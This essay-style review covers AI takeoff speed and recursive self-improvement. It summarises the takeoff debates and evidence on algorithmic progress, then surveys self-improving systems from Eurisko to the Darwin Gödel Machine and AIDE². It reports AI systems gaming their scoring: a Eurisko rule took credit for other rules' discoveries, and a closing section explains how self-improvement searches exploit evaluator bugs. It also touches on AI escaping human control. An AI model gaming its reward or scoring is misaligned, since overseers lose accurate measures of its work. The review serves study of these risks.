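The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts much more of the case for a fast takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), he agrees that models are becoming central to the development of their successors. An explosion would also need the self-improvement loop to run by itself, produce bigger gains each time and stay efficient. Lambert expects friction to interfere with all three. He thinks progress will seem more linear than exponential in hindsight.

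One source of friction is that AI research is hard to reduce to a single score. An agent may be able to lower a model's error on a test set without making the model more useful to users. The best researchers get many ideas to work together. Lambert says that over 90% of the challenge in post-training, which turns a raw model into a useful assistant, is gaining the last 1–3% of performance. He also recalls that "AutoML", software that automatically searched for better model designs, caused excitement when he was a doctoral student but never changed his job.

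Each additional agent also helps less. A researcher who goes from working alone to directing three or four agents gains a great deal. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could come up with 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same limit soon, because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, but we can't tell from that number alone how much they would discover. If progress grew only with the fourth root of the number of workers, 10,000 times as many workers would make progress just ten times faster. That is still a large speed-up, so diminishing returns to extra agents don't by themselves rule out rapid progress.

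Money and company politics also slow progress. Lambert notes that the early gains came from small optimisations costing less than $1 million a day. He doubts that companies would let agents use billions of dollars' worth of computing power unsupervised.

Patel replies that AI research has many results that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematics problems it solves. Developers built reasoning models to solve school mathematics and simple coding problems, and those models then became useful in other fields. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) concludes that automated research would produce so much progress in a single year that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030.

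Cindy Wu objected that defining a measure that systems can't game is most of the work. Patel answered that much of the improvement in training data has come from better filtering and better synthetic data, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. The spread of reasoning models is good evidence that narrow research can have broad results, but weaker evidence that AI can manage the process, because human researchers decided which measures to trust and when to abandon them.

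Yudkowsky objects that a gentle takeoff would need diminishing returns of just the right strength, and this objection also applies to Lambert's steady trend. *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026) offers a possible answer, describing self-improvement as "a tool to sustain progress in the face of exponential costs". If each further gain from scaling costs several times more than the last, AI's help may go into maintaining the old pace.

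He would change his mind if AI began to make foundational breakthroughs that took real imagination, and he acknowledges that the leading companies may have seen some in private. He expects the cycle of designing and running experiments to become ten times faster soon, but he doesn't expect the same speedup in forming hypotheses or building intuition. The forecasts he reports from other researchers vary widely. John Schulman expects AI to make AI researchers ten times as productive in about two years, while Charlie O'Neill expects it to take five to ten.

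The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan sees similar friction in whole organisations. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they release software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects AI to take over any work that people can specify as a task, leaving them with the work in between that is harder to define. He hopes this bottleneck will last, because it helps people stay in control. A company that wanted a fast takeoff would try to remove it.

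### What the "self" in self-improvement refers to

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is. Because a group of AI agents usually consists of many copies with the same training, he expects them to converge on the same tasks and ideas. He compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound turns into noise. Amplifying improvement would require a source of variety and a signal that separates good changes from bad ones.

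His objection centres on the signal, a point he takes from *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers. The survey observes that every improvement loop depends on some signal being able to replace human judgement. It ranks the available signals from formal proof checkers, the strongest, down to a model's own assessment of its work, and finds that systems improve more where the signal is stronger. In nearly all the papers, people still audit the results. What improves is therefore a combination of models, tests and people, and calling it a "self" credits the model with work that others did.

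Salvaggio supports this with an experiment in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished conference submissions. The people who wrote the submissions graded the results. The agents could build the software for the experiments, but they made poor use of feedback and did not start over when an approach was clearly not working.

A supporter of fast takeoff can accept most of this, because neither Good's feedback process nor the loop that Chan and colleagues describe requires a single self. Developers could also get variety by combining different models or giving agents different starting points, and Salvaggio himself says that supplying it is "not an impossible task". The speed of a takeoff would then depend on how quickly signals can replace the remaining human judgements. Chen and colleagues identify one that may take the longest to replace, which is choosing what is worth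 testing; even a perfect proof checker, for example, can't determine which theorems are worth proving.

### A one-in-five chance of an explosion

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has doubts about a software-only takeoff. This was the main point of disagreement between him and Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion released on 27 November. Erdil says the feedback loop would have to continue through many tenfold improvements before it died out, producing something like ten years of progress in six months.

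He doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in this and gives it a 10–20% chance in the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040. He nevertheless expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. His dates have also moved a long way since an April 2025 interview with Patel, when he expected artificial general intelligence to take another three decades.

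Kokotajlo puts the chance of an explosion above 50%. He thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. Once that happens, he expects today's weaknesses, such as models' need for large amounts of data to learn something, to disappear fairly quickly. Erdil doubts that acceleration, so automating the research would not settle their disagreement.

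The two men pointed out that their estimates are not so far apart. To move from 20% to 50%, Erdil would need evidence that is four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. A few good measurements might provide that evidence, so it is useful to know which measurements would differ between the two cases.

### What gradual progress would look like

If Hanson is right, rival companies will stay close together, because discoveries spread and no company has all the good ideas. A lead that grew with every generation of models would be evidence against his view. Lambert already sees two or three companies pulling away from the rest, which is more concentration than Hanson's view suggests but still far from a single winner. Even if rivals stay close, takeoff could be fast, because several companies could accelerate together. And if companies keep their best models for internal use,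 a growing lead might not show up in public rankings.

In 2018, Christiano predicted that AI would have large economic effects before the most powerful AI arrived. Annual growth in world output would reach 9%, enough to double output in eight years, and then 19% before it reached 100%. These effects should show up in AI revenue earlier than in world output, because AI revenue can multiply many times while still too small to noticeably affect the total.

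Chollet and Lambert treat the amount of research behind each gain as the key measure. Suppose a company improves its models by 10 points every year while its research effort, including the work of AI agents, grows from 100 units to 300 and then 900. Its scores rise in a straight line, but the research needed per point rises from 10 units to 30 and then 90, as Chollet and Lambert would expect. That rise alone doesn't show that progress will stay gradual. If AI increased the research effort tenfold in a year and the research needed per point only tripled, progress would still be more than three times as fast.

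If Lambert's account is right, companies should also see in their own records that coding and routine experiments speed up much more than the models themselves improve, and that this gap grows as they add agents. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about advanced AI, describes the opposite pattern, in which each generation of models takes over more of the research and gives a bigger boost than the last. Both patterns could begin with the same modest speed-up, so a company would need to follow several generations to tell them apart.

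Testing Erdil's doubts requires comparing successive generations of AI on the same computing power, because a company that keeps buying chips can speed up without any software explosion. Salvaggio's objection suggests also varying how much the human staff contribute. If a team of agents kept improving its successors for several rounds after people stopped choosing its problems and judging its results, calling the process self-improvement would be much easier to defend.

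## Whether scaling, brute-force search or single insights drive progress

How much warning a fast takeoff would give depends partly on where the gains come from. If a single insight can make a system many times more capable, a small team might find the decisive one using computers it already has, while every published trend looks normal. If gains come from scaling or brute-force search, developers first have to buy chips, find electricity and pay for many trials. Outsiders can see much of that spending, and supplies of chips and power limit how fast it can grow. Yudkowsky's sudden jump fits the single-insight case, while Hanson's steady accumulation is closer to the case of scaling or search.

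Search also tends to give diminishing returns. If the quality of candidate programs follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 candidates will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9. Running a thousand times as many trials therefore increases the gain by only about 50%.

Search and scaling can still be fast, though. A search does much better if each round starts from the last round's winners, as in Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, or if the system learns which changes are worth trying. AI can also write the code for experiments, run them around the clock and fix the faults that hold up large training runs. A fast takeoff could come entirely from ordinary trial and error done very quickly. And an insight can take a long time to matter if it needs a lot of computing power to make much difference.

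### Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, a year after he beat an earlier version. It examined about 200 million positions a second. Its engineers also gave it thousands of patterns for judging positions and a library of openings that grandmasters helped prepare, but its basic method of searching through possible moves was decades old.

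Better software still mattered in chess. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes a 2013 study by the researcher Katja Grace, who compared progress in chess, Go and several other kinds of computing. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from better hardware, and they mostly came in small steps that made a fairly smooth curve over the years. Progress in these fields therefore doesn't seem to have come from single insights, though Grace thought the fields might be unusually fast-moving.

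Deep Blue's approach worked less well in Go, because a player has far more moves to choose from than in chess and it is harder to tell who is ahead. The first Go program dates from 1968, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, and programs had probably overtaken human beginners by 1987. They reached superhuman play thirty years later, with DeepMind's AlphaGo in May 2017.

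AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced that October, was simpler and stronger than earlier versions, which had trained on expert games and used two neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero began with only the rules and used one network for both tasks. A search procedure looked ahead from each position and found better moves than the network would have picked. The network then trained to predict those better moves, which improved the next search. After three days of playing against itself, AlphaGo Zero was superhuman.

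Yudkowsky saw this as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he pointed out that DeepMind had discarded centuries of accumulated human knowledge of Go and got a better player. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson's view, that kind of knowledge was supposed to prevent rapid gains. DeepMind also hadn't needed parts from a market of specialised companies. Go programs had gone from posing no challenge to professionals to beating everyone in about two years, without any self-improvement. Yudkowsky admitted that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, and that he would have lost money betting against progress this fast.

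Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or making predictions by linear regression. AlphaGo Zero was another such tool, and he saw no reason to think it was the last one that general AI would need. Most software solves problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and managing the complexity is the hard part.

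Hanson had made a related point on Overcoming Bias about an earlier Go program. A single innovation can transform one company's product, but a nation grows steadily because it combines the work of many teams. He thought a Go program was like a product, while general AI would have to be as broad as a nation. He said a dataset of software projects could change his mind if it showed that some kinds of AI had made unusually large and general gains.

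One reader offered a small piece of such data from Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. The winning program had gained about 400 rating points in a year. A couple of changes added about 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many added less. The gains were uneven, but no single idea accounted for most of the total.

On Go itself, I would say that the result favours Yudkowsky, if that were a judgement a single game could bear.

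Nothing in Hanson's account suggested that a program could discard centuries of knowledge and improve. But AlphaGo Zero also played nearly five million practice games in those three days, with a search at every move. It combined a better design, brute-force search and a large amount of computing power, and it worked because the rules of Go make it trivial to determine with certainty who won each game.

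### The Bitter Lesson and the scaling hypothesis

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), drew on both chess and Go in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that systems with built-in human knowledge repeatedly lost to search and learning, general methods that could use more and more computing power. Yudkowsky had taken Go as proof of what a better design could do, whereas Sutton thought the best designs built in little human knowledge and relied on cheap computation.

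The writer Gwern Branwen went further in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after OpenAI introduced GPT-3. That model had much the same design as GPT-2 but more than 100 times as many parameters, and it could pick up many tasks from a few examples without further training. Branwen argued that scaling might be enough to produce general intelligence, because a simple network with a general learning task would develop increasingly sophisticated abilities as developers gave it more compute and data.

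Kokotajlo reread Yudkowsky's essay after GPT-3 and thought much of it applied to language models too, since a plain Transformer with a huge amount of compute had beaten many specialised programs. Yudkowsky later said that AI had needed even less complicated design than he had expected. He also saw that this weakened part of his own picture, because if developers could reach human level just by scaling, AI might spend some time at interesting levels short of superintelligence. Others in the debate think language models contradicted both men, because they needed neither a secret ingredient nor thousands of separate modules.

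### Dividing past progress into parts

Several groups have tried to measure how much each source of progress contributed. They usually measure *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times less computing power a new method needs to match an old one. The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023. Training compute grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period.

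That method gives a total without identifying the ideas behind it. To identify them, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements one at a time from a small modern Transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7×, but the measured combined gain over an older design was 7.9×, because the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for changes they hadn't tested brought the total for small models to about 76×.

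Comparing designs at several sizes revealed much of the missing gain. Before the Transformer, many language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time. A Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a fairly easy level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

This happens because the two designs improve at different rates. A model's error, above a floor that training can't remove, falls roughly as a power of the compute *C*. Suppose this part of the error is *a*/*C*^α for the LSTM and *b*/*C*^β for the Transformer, where β is larger than α. The Transformer's compute advantage then grows in proportion to *C*^(1 − α/β). If α/β were 0.75, every 10,000-fold increase in compute would make the advantage ten times larger. An improvement that changes only *b* reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, and most of the smaller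 improvements seem to be of this kind.

The second large contribution came from correcting a mistake. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published rules for dividing a compute budget between model size and training data, but these recommended too little data. DeepMind researchers corrected this in 2022, using a model called Chinchilla. The mistake had wasted very little compute at the sizes OpenAI tested, but it wasted more as training runs grew.

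Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the training runs of 2023. Because the gains multiply, counting doublings is the fairest way to compare them.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 1.9 | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6× | 1.4 | 12% |
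| Total | 3,360× | 11.7 | 100% |

The share of progress from each type of change seems more reliable than the total. The version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for the 2026 ICML conference gave a total of 6,930×, about twice the latest figure, but scale-dependent changes account for close to 90% of the doublings in both versions. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho criticises the study for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude from small experiments. The study also didn't test improvements in data, and it covers only the period before reasoning models.

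The same models can appear to improve quickly or not at all, depending on what they are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger models that use "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the network for each word. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers of the same period stays at 2×. A company could therefore report rapid algorithmic progress when it was only scaling up an old idea.

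### Newer estimates and the role of data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of the public datasets and model recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by 12.0×, and better models by 3.7×. The comparison doesn't measure the gain from the Transformer, which was introduced in 2017. The main advances in data were larger collections of web pages and better filters, including programs trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

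Patel and Han still credit model research with making it possible to use more compute, because much of it stopped large training runs from failing. They also suspect that careful data filtering helps small models more than large ones. But work on data is well suited to automation. As the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel, automated researchers could try many datasets and keep whichever produced the best models.

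Estimates of the overall speed still vary a lot. Patel and Han's figures imply a gain of about 1.9× a year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the compute needed to match GPT-2's predictions fell 700× between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. Ho's best guess, which includes training after pretraining, is 10× a year, with a plausible range from 2× to 50×. At 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho doesn't think their designs differ nearly enough to explain that, and attributes the gains to better data and to a few ideas that help at scale.

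Reasoning models are the best recent candidate for a single large insight. They are trained on problems with checkable answers and write long chains of reasoning before they respond. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that early ones improved as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have with ten times the pretraining compute.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, but GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149. This advance still needed scale. Ho thinks reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2.

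### When an insight has to wait for compute

These findings complicate the idea that insights come without warning. The Transformer was public from 2017, and much of its advantage appeared only as companies trained larger models over the following years, when anyone could observe it. The next such idea would arrive when enormous data centres already exist. Suppose researchers had missed the Transformer until 2023 and then tried it in a training run of that year's size. On Gundlach's figures, they would have gained about 350× at once. The example is artificial, since companies would be unlikely to have built so much capacity for LSTMs, but it shows how plentiful compute could turn a gradual gain into a sudden one.

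Something similar may have happened at OpenAI in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research all at once. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right. A jump like this could come from a new insight, AI doing the research, or old ideas that finally got enough compute.

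The difference matters for a software-only takeoff, in which compute would hardly grow. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the difference with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the newer model with 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the company reports a gain of about 3×. With the 2025 compute budget, the gain from the 2026 methods might be only 2.5×.

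Davidson believes that companies compare methods every few months, which would keep this error small. Ho sees a more serious obstacle, but thinks better training data might overcome it. Companies could help settle this by publishing the comparison at a fixed budget.

### Anthropic's argument about "eureka" moments

Anthropic argued in June 2026 that if big ideas are rare, an AI that never has one might still do most of the research work. It says that "eureka!" moments, such as the Transformer and mixture of experts, come years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude now does well. Even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, Anthropic would expect progress to keep accelerating, because each researcher could direct far more work.

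Anthropic also raises the objection that choosing what to work on may matter most. The figures from Gundlach and colleagues partly support this. Without the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, the remaining changes they count account for only 2.6× over eleven years. Including Patel and Han's 12× from data would raise that to about 31×, if the two figures can be combined at all, which is still far below 3,360×. Incremental work may fill most of a researcher's time but produce a minority of the gains. However, the Transformer would have mattered much less without years of incremental work on larger training runs, and mixture of experts, Anthropic's other example, contributed only about 2× by the estimate Gundlach and colleagues use.

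Anthropic accepts that the judgement of a great researcher might not come from more compute and data. In that case, progress might stall without a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer. Anthropic considers this unlikely because no ability it can measure has levelled off so far.

The Transformer may also have been less of a sudden insight than it now seems. Patel reports that Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers already knew that attention, its central mechanism, helped models to train in parallel and to connect distant parts of a text. A system that kept trying combinations of known ideas might have found it, especially since the Transformer beats the LSTM even in small experiments. The Chinchilla correction would have been harder to find that way, because the mistake it fixed hardly showed at small scale.

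### What the mathematics results show

The strongest evidence that AI can supply ideas comes from mathematics. Patel recalls that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In October 2026 an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts the same month, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

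Blind search can't explain results like these. At Deep Blue's speed, a search could examine about 60 trillion candidates in 88 hours. But there are more than 10²⁹ possible strings of 20 symbols from a 30-symbol alphabet, and a proof is far longer than 20 symbols. The model must be good at picking steps worth trying, which is much of what people mean by having an idea in a hard problem.

It is less clear that AI can decide which problems are worth solving. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel agrees that progress has been fastest where answers are easy to verify, as with counterexamples. In one example from early December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper in which Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional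 spaces, by constructing a counterexample, according to the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. But Patel also counters that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without any ability to ask powerful questions.

The mathematician Terence Tao, in an interview with Patel before the autumn results, discussed selection bias in reports of AI discoveries. A list of successes means little if nobody knows how many attempts failed. For the October release, the number of failures is roughly known. Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it made progress on about 9% of them. That rate is very high for open problems, but it also shows how far a system can get by trying many questions that people have already written down.

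### Whether research directions can be checked like proofs

Patel thinks this ability will matter even more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians care about proofs largely because they want to understand something, so a new concept can be worth more than a long list of solved problems. AI companies mainly want methods that produce better models, whether or not anyone understands why they work. Trying thousands of modest ideas could therefore be a very good way to improve AI, even though it would be a strange way to do mathematics.

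The weak point is that improvements to AI are harder to check than formal proofs. A computer can verify a formal proof quickly and with near certainty, and the proof remains correct on a larger machine, whereas a change to an AI model may help in a small experiment and fail in a large one. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A company that can run only twenty large tests a year gets only twenty reliable answers, however many ideas its AI systems produce.

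Choosing the right measure is also difficult. Pretraining loss, one of the measures Patel proposed in reply to Cindy Wu, is extremely easy to verify. But a company that judged its models only by pretraining loss would have seen almost no difference between GPT-4o and o3, and so missed one of the largest advances of recent years.

Whole research directions take even longer to judge. Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, discussed with Patel how it can take a century to find out whether a conceptual breakthrough in mathematics was worthwhile. AI researchers find out sooner, often within a few years, and companies can follow several directions at once. They can also train a series of small models to predict how a method will perform at larger sizes, although such predictions can be wrong, as the 2020 rules for balancing model size and data were. Slow checking would therefore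 limit how quickly AI could find the next big idea, but it would not make the search impossible.

Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with contributions from AI. Those breakthroughs would show that AI can supply the rare ideas as well as the routine work only if they held up in large training runs on a fixed compute budget and the AI had chosen the research direction itself.

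## Self-improving systems built so far, and whether they get better at improving

It can take years to judge a new direction in AI research, but a small program that rewrites itself can go through dozens of revisions in a week, and its builders can save every version. Researchers have been building such programs since the 1970s, and many of the programs got better at their tasks. It is harder to say whether any also got better at improving themselves, because few experiments measured the two separately.

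### Eurisko and the rule that took the credit

The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began work on Eurisko in 1976 to overcome a limit of his previous program, the Automated Mathematician, which invented mathematical concepts by altering short pieces of code. That program couldn't change the heuristics, or rules of thumb, that Lenat had written to guide it. Eurisko treated its heuristics as another subject to investigate, so a rule could generate possible changes to other rules or to itself. Each rule had a numerical worth that rose when the rule contributed to a valuable discovery.

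Eurisko's best-known success came in the national championship of a war game, Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players design a fleet of starships on a trillion-credit budget. It simulated battles, altered the designs and turned what worked into new rules. It settled on large numbers of slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons. The Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026) recounts in *How AI Is Learning to Improve Itself Step by Step* that Eurisko won in 1981, and again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules.

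How much of this was Lenat's own work is disputed. He regularly went through Eurisko's results, deleting rules he thought were bad and rewarding ones he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victory and Eurisko 40%, and said neither could have won alone. Sceptics already doubted his account of the Automated Mathematician. Two British researchers thought his account made that program sound more systematic than it was. Lenat didn't release Eurisko's code, so outsiders couldn't rerun it without him.

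Even if Lenat's 60/40 split is right, it doesn't show whether Eurisko got better at improving, because he was also improving the system. If the later rules were better than the early ones, that may be because Eurisko had learned to write better rules or because Lenat kept throwing out the bad ones.

One rule in Eurisko reached nearly the highest possible worth without discovering anything, by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable discovery. Nobody had programmed this behavior. Eurisko produced many variations on its rules, and the scoring system happened to reward this one.

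Eurisko also ran out of good changes to make. Lenat thought this was because its heuristics were longer and more complicated than the Automated Mathematician's concepts, so most small changes to them produced nonsense. The concepts were only a few lines long, and a small random change often produced another meaningful one. Lenat could reduce the problem by giving Eurisko a vocabulary suited to each subject, but he had to build each vocabulary by hand. This effort led him to start Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge for computers. Language models have largely removed the problem of nonsensical changes, because the changes they propose to a program usually make sense, even when they don't help.

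### Programs that rewrite the code around a model

Most recent self-improving systems leave the language model alone and rewrite its *harness*, the code that writes the model's prompts, gives it tools and keeps a record of what it has tried. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program they called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a way to score it, asks GPT-4 for better versions and returns the best one. Since the improver is itself a piece of code, it can also work on itself:

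*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*)

Here *L* is the language model and *û* is an improver's score, the average quality of the solutions it produces on ordinary tasks. The old improver *I*ₜ₋₁ appears twice because it is applied to itself.

The main task was to work out which digits in a string of zeros and ones determine its label when some of the labels are wrong. With GPT-4, the average score rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. With the weaker GPT-3.5, it fell, and only 3 of 25 runs gained 3% or more. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable ideas but implemented them badly, and the badly written improver then had to produce the next one.

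Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers after four rounds and tested it on five new tasks. On a logic problem called 3-SAT, the original improver reached 21% and the new one 75%. On finding the pattern without wrong labels, the scores were 59% and 82%, but on assigning facilities to locations they were 20.6% and 22.1%. The later version was better at improving other programs, but the experiment didn't test whether it was also better at improving improvers.

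The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (DGM; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is named partly after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so the DGM relies on tests. It keeps an archive of coding agents, which are models with tools for writing and running code. In each round it picks an agent, favouring high scorers with few offspring. The agent reads the records of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new agent takes the tests and enters the archive if it can still edit code.

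After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38% on the tasks used during the search, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, so about a third of the apparent gain disappeared in the wider test. The rest looks genuine, since the best agent also did much better than the original when Zhang and colleagues ran both with a different model or tested them on the benchmark that the search had not used.

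Two further experiments removed parts of the system. In one, there was no archive, so each agent could build only on the latest version. One bad change then held back every later version, and the system made very little progress. With the archive, scores in the best agent's lineage twice fell below the parent's before recovering. In the other experiment, the original agent made all the changes, even to its more capable descendants, and scores rose at first but levelled off early.

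That second experiment is evidence of recursive gain, since the main difference from the full system was which agent made the changes. But if a run happens to find a very useful feature early, all its later agents benefit, whether or not they are good at making changes. Averaging out such luck would take many runs, and one run on SWE-bench lasts about two weeks.

### When the best coder is a poor ancestor

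The DGM is built on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at modifying code, including its own. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) found that an agent's score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. Suppose agent A solves 40% of the tasks and its descendants average 39%, while agent B solves 35% and its descendants average 45%. A search based only on each agent's own score would start from A. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine pools the results of all of an agent's descendants, so it would come to favour B.

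Wang and colleagues report that their system outperformed earlier self-improving coding agents on SWE-bench and Polyglot while using less computing time. With GPT-5, its best agent matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on a smaller version of SWE-bench. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement (2026)* describes the theory behind the method, which is that under certain assumptions, a program with access to the true value of each line of descendants could imitate Schmidhuber's ideal machine.

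Successful descendants don't prove that their ancestor was good at improving agents. Descendants inherit the ancestor's code, so a capable agent can have capable descendants even if it makes no useful changes. To find out which of two agents is the better improver, researchers would need to have both work on the same third agent.

Later systems have varied the search further. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes Group-Evolving Agents, which combines changes from different branches of the agents' family tree. This may find good agents sooner, but people designed the better search procedure, so it is not a recursive gain by the agents.

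### AlphaEvolve's effect on the training of Gemini

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, improved part of the process that produces the models it runs on. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the best programs go into later prompts as examples. One change it found gave a 23% speedup in a calculation used to train Gemini, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It also found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which freed about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

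These are useful savings, and the first also shortened the engineering work from weeks to days. But a 1% saving contributes little to a feedback loop. If every generation of Gemini found another 1% saving, halving the training time would take 69 generations. Faster training also doesn't by itself make the next Gemini better at finding savings. Google didn't report a comparison of AlphaEvolve attempting the same improvement with an older and a newer model.

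### Seven improvements in eight days

Weco AI applied a similar approach to an agent that does AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system, AIDE², which has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a measurable goal, such as training a more accurate model, and edits the code until it has spent a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's own code. The system keeps a rewrite only if it scores better on data that the research agent never sees. Since every version has the same budget, a better score means more progress per dollar.

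In eight days without human intervention, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent divided its effort among several strategies instead of always refining its best attempt, and it replaced its full history with short summaries, which made some prompts about 50 times shorter.

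Srikanth and colleagues also tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection. Higher is better in every row.

| Benchmark | Original agent | After step 47 | After step 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| Machine-learning research code (%) | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
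| Weather forecasting | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The gains carried over even to weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks, so AIDE² made real progress. Most of it came early. Between steps 47 and 85, only the programming-contest score improved by more than the margin of error.

The table also can't show a recursive gain, because the same human-built Weco agent ran the outer loop throughout and wrote all 99 proposals. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, however, *X* improved seven times while the improver *I* stayed the same. To learn whether the new agents were better improvers, Weco had to put one of them in the outer loop, which it did in a separate experiment.

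### How systems come to exploit their own scoring

A self-improving system keeps changes that raise its score, including any that do so only by triggering a bug in the scoring. The more changes it tries, the more likely it is to find such a bug. Suppose real improvements add at most three points, but one proposal in a thousand triggers a bug that adds 30. A search that tries ten proposals has about a 1% chance of triggering the bug. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 proposals and to over 99% with 5,000. Once the search finds the bug, later versions are built from the one that triggers it.

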